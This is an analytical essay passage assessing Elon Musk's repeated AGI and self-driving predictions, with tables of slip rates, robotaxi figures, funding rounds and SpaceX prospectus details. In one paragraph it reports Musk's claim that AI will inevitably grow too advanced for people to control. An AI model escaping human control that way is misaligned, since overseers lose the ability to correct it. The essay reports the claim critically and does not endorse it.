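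| July 2026 | All-humans | July 2031 | 5 years | "May", "my guess" | Open |
| August 31, 2026 | Superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | 16 months | None | Open |

Musk has only two misses so far, both concerning the same event, so the lead times of his predictions are more informative. In July 2023 he said AI smarter than any one human was five or six years away. By April 2024 he had cut that to about two years, and most of his dates since then have been one to two years ahead. He has also become less careful in his wording. His two unhedged predictions are from June 2025 and August 2026, whereas forecasters usually hedge more once their dates start to slip.

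### How fast the dates recede

The slip rate is how far the predicted date moved between two predictions, divided by the time between them. A forecaster who sticks to one date has a rate of 0, and one who says "in two years" every year has a rate of 1.

In April 2024, Musk's date for the one-human threshold was the end of 2025. In September 2026, he told Chollet that AI would beat humans in all fields by the end of 2027. The deadline moved back 24 months in 29.5 months, so each month of waiting brought it only about 0.186 months, or six days, closer. It was about 21 months away at the start of this period and 15.3 months away at the end. If the pattern continued, that remaining gap would take about 82 months to close, and the threshold would arrive in the summer of 2033.

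In April 2024, Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than all humans combined in five years. In July 2026, he still put it around five years away. His predicted date had moved later by about one year for each year that passed, and it would never arrive if it kept moving at that rate.

A rate of 1 can be rational for an event that might happen at any moment. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of five years and hasn't decayed after two, it still has an even chance of decaying in the next five. But Musk argues from a curve of growing computing power, which reaches a given level on a particular date, and that date should change only if the curve does. In the July 2026 interview, he said AI was "pretty much happening as I thought it would". If so, he had no reason to move the date by 27 months.

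Both rates are rough, because each depends on just two statements and Musk has made many. Other pairs give very different answers:

| First statement | Second statement | Movement of the deadline | Time between | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022: AGI by 2029 | August 2026: anything digital by the end of 2027 | 24 months earlier | 51 months | −0.5 |
| July 2023: one-human by July 2029 | August 2026: the same | 18 months earlier | 38 months | −0.5 |
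| April 2024: one-human by April 2026 at the outside | August 2026: the same | 21 months later | 29 months | 0.7 |
| April 2024: one-human by the end of 2025 | September 2026: all fields by "maybe 2028" | 36 months later | 29.5 months | 1.2 |
| January 2026: one-human no later than 2027 | August 2026: anything digital by the end of 2027 | None | 7 months | 0 |
| March 2024: all-humans by 2029 or 2030 | Late 2025: all-humans by 2030 | None | 21 months | 0 |
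| December 2024: all-humans maybe by 2028 | July 2026: all-humans by July 2031 | 31 months later | 19 months | 1.6 |

Marcus measured the slip from Musk's April 2024 prediction, which set one of the earliest dates Musk has ever given and so makes the slip look as large as possible. A defender could start from 2022 instead and say that Musk now expects AGI two years sooner than he did then. Both comparisons use correct dates, but the defender's is weaker because the 2022 tweet didn't define AGI and its phrase "I'd be surprised" suggests an outer limit rather than a best guess.

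The fairest comparison is between two statements that use nearly the same words for the same threshold. In April 2024, in the version that Marcus transcribed, Musk's "guess" was that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". In April 2026 he told a jury that his "guess" was that AI would "probably" be smarter than any human "next year". If both statements refer to the end of the year, his date moved from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027. That is a slip of 24 months in just under 25, or nearly one month for every month that passed.

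### The record on self-driving cars

Musk has been giving dates for self-driving cars for longer than for AGI, and most of those dates have passed.

| When | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla began using robotaxis without a safety monitor aboard in January 2026 |
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla gave no such demonstration by then |
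| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had none |
| January 2025 | Paid rides in Austin from June 2025, with nobody aboard to supervise | The service opened that June, with safety monitors |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population by the end of 2025 | About 135 cars, in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area |

The launch dates and the count of 135 come from *Tesla Robotaxi*, an online encyclopedia entry. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service To Whole Austin Metro Area* (2026) reports favorably on the service's growth but also mentions the missed target for half the population.

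In 2015 Musk expected complete autonomy within two years. It took ten, even if a small service in one city counts. In April 2019 he allowed at most 20 months for robotaxis, and the first ones without monitors came after 81. The waits were about five and four times as long as he had predicted. His short-range predictions were much more accurate. The Austin service opened in the month he had named, although with a person in each car. Tesla's later schedule was also not far off. The company announced seven more metropolitan areas for the first half of 2026. It opened Orlando and Tampa in late July, and by early November it was running cars without monitors in all seven areas except Phoenix and Las Vegas.

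Tesla's service has since grown quickly. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports that its cars had driven a total of 380,000 miles without monitors by late July and more than a million by September 3. Tesla then had more than 200 such cars, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) reports that on November 2 Fort Worth became the seventh city with no monitors aboard, and that all seven are in Texas and Florida.

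In October Musk announced that the competition with Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, "was never a real contest". Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, found that the numbers behind this compared Tesla's best week in Austin with Waymo's weekly average there for April through June. Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles without monitors in that week, in mid-October, while Waymo averaged 406,000. Nationally, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in that quarter, seven times Tesla's 558,000 in its best week.

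On December 2 Tesla said that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the company didn't make clear whether this includes miles with a supervisor. If all the miles were unsupervised, Tesla must have averaged at least 840,000 a week since mid-October, 50 percent more than in its best week before then. The service was growing fast enough for that to be possible. Kothari cites a crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 vehicles, which is up from about a dozen in June 2025 but only about 0.1 percent of the million that Musk had promised for 2020.

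Tesla also says the Cybercab, its car without a steering wheel, may reach private buyers by the end of 2026. Dow points out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (2026) that buyers wouldn't be able to use it. Musk could meet that date without delivering what a buyer would expect.

This record is good evidence that Musk's long-range dates are too early, but much weaker evidence of how early. If the one-human threshold also takes four or five times as long as he said in April 2024, AI will reach it in 2031 or 2032. But that multiplier comes from one technology at one company, and there are two reasons to doubt that it applies here.

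Musk's self-driving predictions were about a project he ran himself. He chose to rely on cameras when most competitors also used laser sensors, and if Tesla was late, his prediction failed. His AI dates mostly concern the whole field, so they come true if any laboratory succeeds. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in a suburb of Phoenix in October 2020, the year Musk had given for Tesla. He was badly wrong about Tesla, but a prediction that some company would offer driverless rides that year would have been right. His self-driving record is therefore a better guide to when Grok 5 will be AGI than to when some company will build AGI.

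A car also has to work almost every time. Marcus argued in 2022 that self-driving had taken so long because of rare situations, and a car that handles 99 percent of them is still dangerous. But an AI that proves one theorem in ten attempts is extremely useful. So the self-driving record is most relevant to work that AI has to do reliably, such as running a company's payroll without supervision. OpenAI's agents still fail often at such work. The record is weak evidence about how soon AI will make discoveries, where Musk's early dates have held up best.

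### Sincere optimism

The simplest explanation for the early dates is that Musk believes them. He has admitted more than once to making predictions that were too early. On a Tesla earnings call in July 2023, a week after he announced xAI, he called himself "the boy who cried FSD" (Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software). He explained that a new version of the software improves quickly at first, and he expects it to keep improving at that rate. Then progress levels off, and Tesla needs another new approach before the software can improve further.

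That is a good account of how an honest person could be wrong year after year, and it may apply to AI as well. Each new method, such as training models to reason step by step, has brought a burst of progress, and someone who extrapolates from the middle of a burst will predict a date that is too early. But on the same call, just after describing this error, Musk repeated it by predicting that the software would be better than a human driver by the end of 2023, which it wasn't.

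Psychologists have found similar overoptimism in students. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students expected to take 34 days on average and took about 56. Even their estimates for the case where everything went as badly as possible averaged only 49 days. Musk also missed an outer limit, his April 2024 prediction of "within two years". The researchers found that people make this error about their own projects but not about other people's. If Musk is like the students, he should be more overoptimistic about Grok than about the rest of the field, and his record fits that fairly well.

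Musk says similar things in private. In December 2025 he gave xAI's staff much the same date as he gave the public. In August 2026 he spoke to Cursor's employees for the first time since SpaceX bought the company for $60 billion. According to *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026), which relies on a report by The Information, Musk told them that AI will inevitably become too advanced for people to control, and that this is why his company has to build it before others do.

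Landymore calls this nonsense, because it shouldn't matter who builds something that nobody will be able to control. More charitably, Musk may think that whoever builds the first such AI will shape its values, just as parents influence what kind of adults their children become without being able to control those adults. He has made versions of this argument to both employees and reporters in the three years since he launched xAI in 2023, which makes it more likely that he is sincere.

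It is weaker evidence that he believes any particular date. Landymore doesn't report that he gave one, and a new owner has an obvious reason to tell engineers that their work is urgent. Musk has also ignored every bet that Marcus offered him, which fits a less certain belief. The odds on one of those bets should have appealed to him if he meant what he said about Grok 5.

### Commercial interest

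Musk's AI business spends far more than it earns, so it depends on investors' expectations. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that the company's AI segment took in $3.2 billion in 2025 and had an operating loss of $6.4 billion. AI also accounted for 61 percent of SpaceX's capital spending that year and 76 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) concluded that the share sale depended more on hopes of growth and "investor servility to Musk" than on the existing business. A chief executive in this position gains a great deal if investors think AGI is a year or two away.

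If money drives the dates, they should get earlier when he is raising it. Krietzberg, in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?*, lists two rounds of $6 billion each in 2024 and one of $20 billion in January 2026. Adding xAI's other large fundraising and the SpaceX share sale gives six occasions:

| Money | What Musk predicted around that time |
|---|---|
| December 2023: xAI files to raise up to $1 billion | Six days earlier, brought the one-human threshold forward to November 2026 |
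| May 2024: $6 billion | In March and April, brought it forward again, to the end of 2025 |
| December 2024: $6 billion | The same month, brought his guess for all humans combined forward to 2027 or 2028 |
| July 2025: $10 billion in debt and shares | In June, pushed the outside date for the one-human threshold back to the end of 2026 |
| January 2026: $20 billion | The same month, pushed it back to the end of 2027 |
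| June 2026: SpaceX sells $75 billion of shares | In April, moved his best guess from 2026 to 2027 |

All six fundraising events have a prediction within about three months, but this is weak evidence that Musk timed his predictions to them, because xAI raised money so often. About 60 percent of the three years since the end of 2023 falls within two months of one of these events. Musk also talks about AI so often that most rounds would have had a prediction nearby even if he paid no attention to the timing.

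The direction of the changes is a better test, but the result is split. Musk brought a date forward around each of the first three events and pushed one back around each of the last three, which also involved much more money. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed on June 12, more than 12 times as much as either of the 2024 rounds. If Musk simply named early years to attract investors, one would expect him to have done so around the listing.

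He may also have had a legal reason to hold back, because US law restricts how executives can promote a share sale before it happens, and investors can sue over misleading claims. The company published its prospectus on May 20 and could start its formal pitch to investors on June 4, according to Fortune (2026). He made his boldest prediction, that AI would be superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027, on August 31, after the sale was over. That timing fits the commercial explanation, but he had also watched AI improve all summer, which could explain the prediction too.

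### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX is legally responsible for the prospectus in a way that Musk isn't for a casual post. The prospectus summary gives dates for several things that nobody has done before. SpaceX expected its Starship rocket to start delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of 2026, and to start deploying AI data centers in space "as early as 2028". The summary gives no date for AGI, only a statement that larger models "could represent a step change" in reasoning and intelligence.

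In its risk factors, SpaceX is more cautious still, warning that the timelines for its products "may be longer than we currently anticipate" and that some projects may never make money. *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026), a Reuters report on an earlier version, contrasted these warnings with the far more confident vision Musk was presenting in public. The warnings mean little, because the law requires them and lawyers write them for every company. The lack of a date for AGI in the summary is more interesting, because the same lawyers let SpaceX give a year for data centers in orbit. They may have left AGI out because nobody can define it well enough to defend in court. That would be reasonable, but the lack of a clear definition would also be a fair criticism of Musk's predictions.

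SpaceX's market estimate does seem to assume AGI. The company estimates that its products could compete for $28.5 trillion in sales, and Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) calculates that AI makes up 93 percent of this. Software for businesses accounts for $22.7 trillion, about a fifth of what the world produces in a year. Companies probably couldn't spend that much on software unless it did a large share of the work they now pay people to do, which is close to Musk's computer-work threshold. Investors who accept the estimate are betting on something like AGI, but the estimate gives no date they could hold the company to.

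SpaceX's financial interest has also changed. Anthropic has agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing power through May 2029, although either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. At $15 billion a year, that is nearly five times what the whole AI segment earned in 2025. Krietzberg quotes Tejas Dessai, a research director at the investment firm Global X, who thinks the race to develop models "might already be over" and that SpaceX can do well from infrastructure. A company that rents computers to its rivals benefits from excitement about AI in general, whether or not its own model wins. This may be why Musk can now call a competitor's model a masterpiece and still predict superhuman AI by the end of 2027.

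Musk's pay also gives him a reason to care about the share price. He will receive up to 1.3 billion more SpaceX shares if the company's market value reaches certain levels, but most of the shares also require a colony of a million people on Mars, and the rest require enormous data centers in space. Neither condition includes AGI. Money is a good explanation for why he talks about AGI so much and seldom corrects himself, but a poor one for why he names a particular year.

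### Changing definitions

Musk's defenders could say that his dates haven't really slipped, because he was predicting different things. AI that is superhuman at anything digital is harder to build than AI that is smarter overall than any one person, so a later date for it is reasonable. Musk has also described the all-humans threshold in two different ways, putting it five years away each time. To Tangen he spoke of total "sentient compute", which more data centers could supply. Gizmodo's collection of his failed predictions quotes a far more demanding version, AI that is "smarter than all humans working together who are also using computers".

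Musk's changing definitions don't fully explain his changing dates. If they did, harder tasks would get later dates and easier tasks earlier ones. The August 2026 prediction fits that pattern, but several others don't. Musk gave Grok 5 only a 10 percent chance of meeting his October 2025 computer-work definition, which is arguably easier to meet than the one-human threshold. Four months earlier, he had said that AI would certainly pass the one-human threshold by the end of 2026. The date also slipped by about two years between the Tangen interview and his testimony, although he kept the same definition.

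Definitions matter more to how people judge the misses. Musk has used several thresholds, so there is nearly always one whose deadline is still ahead, and sometimes one that AI has already passed. In November 2026, about a year after his first deadline for AI smarter than any human, he announced that superintelligence had arrived, based on a single proof. He may not have planned any of this, since a person who talks casually about a vague idea for three years will contradict himself without trying to. Either way, no single missed deadline forces him to say that he was wrong.

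### A reasonable forecast that runs early

The most charitable explanation is that Musk was right about how fast AI would improve but expected it to reach the levels he predicted somewhat too soon. When he spoke to Tangen, chatbots still struggled with school mathematics. Less than three years later, AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and several forecasters who had expected a much longer wait have moved their dates closer to his.

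Suppose AI passes the one-human threshold at the end of 2027. In April 2024 he expected to wait 21 months, and the real wait would be 45, a little over twice as long. Builders of railways and power stations often do worse, and they have built such things before. Someone who had said 2040 in the same month would be off by 13 years, against Musk's two. He would still be the closer of the two if it took until the middle of 2033, halfway between their dates. (If it takes longer than that, the more cautious forecaster wins.)

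This defense has a lot of truth in it, and critics who laughed at Musk's dates in 2024 should take it seriously. But it works only if AI reaches the threshold fairly soon, and nobody knows yet whether it will. It also defends a less certain forecast than the one Musk made. The problem was less his view of AI than how little room he left for error. Someone who expected fast progress in 2024 could reasonably have said that AI might be smarter than any human by 2026, would more likely get there around 2030, and could take until 2040. Musk said it would "probably" happen the next year, and within two years at the outside.

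Musk's dates for AGI have probably been too early mainly because he is optimistic. He is also early about rockets, cars and his own product releases, even over periods of a few weeks, when he has little to gain from a false date, so he doesn't need a special motive to be early about AGI. He had a better view of the field than most people, which makes the error smaller than it was for cars. He has kept making the same error partly because early dates bring him attention and investment, and partly because loose definitions mean he seldom has to admit to a miss.

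### How journalists treat the dates

In September 2026 Marcus also blamed reporters, saying that they repeat Musk's predictions without checking the earlier ones and so leave him free to make more. In 2022, Marcus and Wadhwa had written that Musk had "misled the public about how far we still have to go".

Many of Musk's interviewers have not pressed him on his earlier predictions. The Moonshots hosts heard him predict AGI for 2026 and didn't ask about 2025. The Economist's editor-in-chief challenged him on many other subjects but let him say that AI was developing as he had expected. Musk can choose his interviewers, and he may not return to one who he feels ambushed him. But a tougher question doesn't guarantee a more careful answer. When Sorkin mentioned Musk's habit of overstating how quickly things happen, Musk responded by naming a date earlier than his last one.

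Writers who didn't need Musk's cooperation have often checked his predictions. Gizmodo ran this headline in December 2025: "Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026 (He Predicted AGI by 2025 Last Year)". The article also noted that he had promised Joe Rogan a demonstration of a flying car by the end of that year. When a reporter asked xAI for comment on the new date, the company sent an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies". Wadhwa and Marcus compared his 2029 date with the self-driving taxis he had promised and not delivered. The websites that grade AI forecasts now keep a public record of his old dates.

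Reporters find Musk's AI predictions harder to check than his claims about cars. Lambert could answer Musk's boast about Waymo within hours because Tesla and Waymo both publish how far their cars drive, and a volunteer project puts the figures on one chart. Nobody publishes a weekly count of the jobs at which AI outperforms the best person, so a reporter on deadline can do little more than compare Musk's latest prediction with his previous one.
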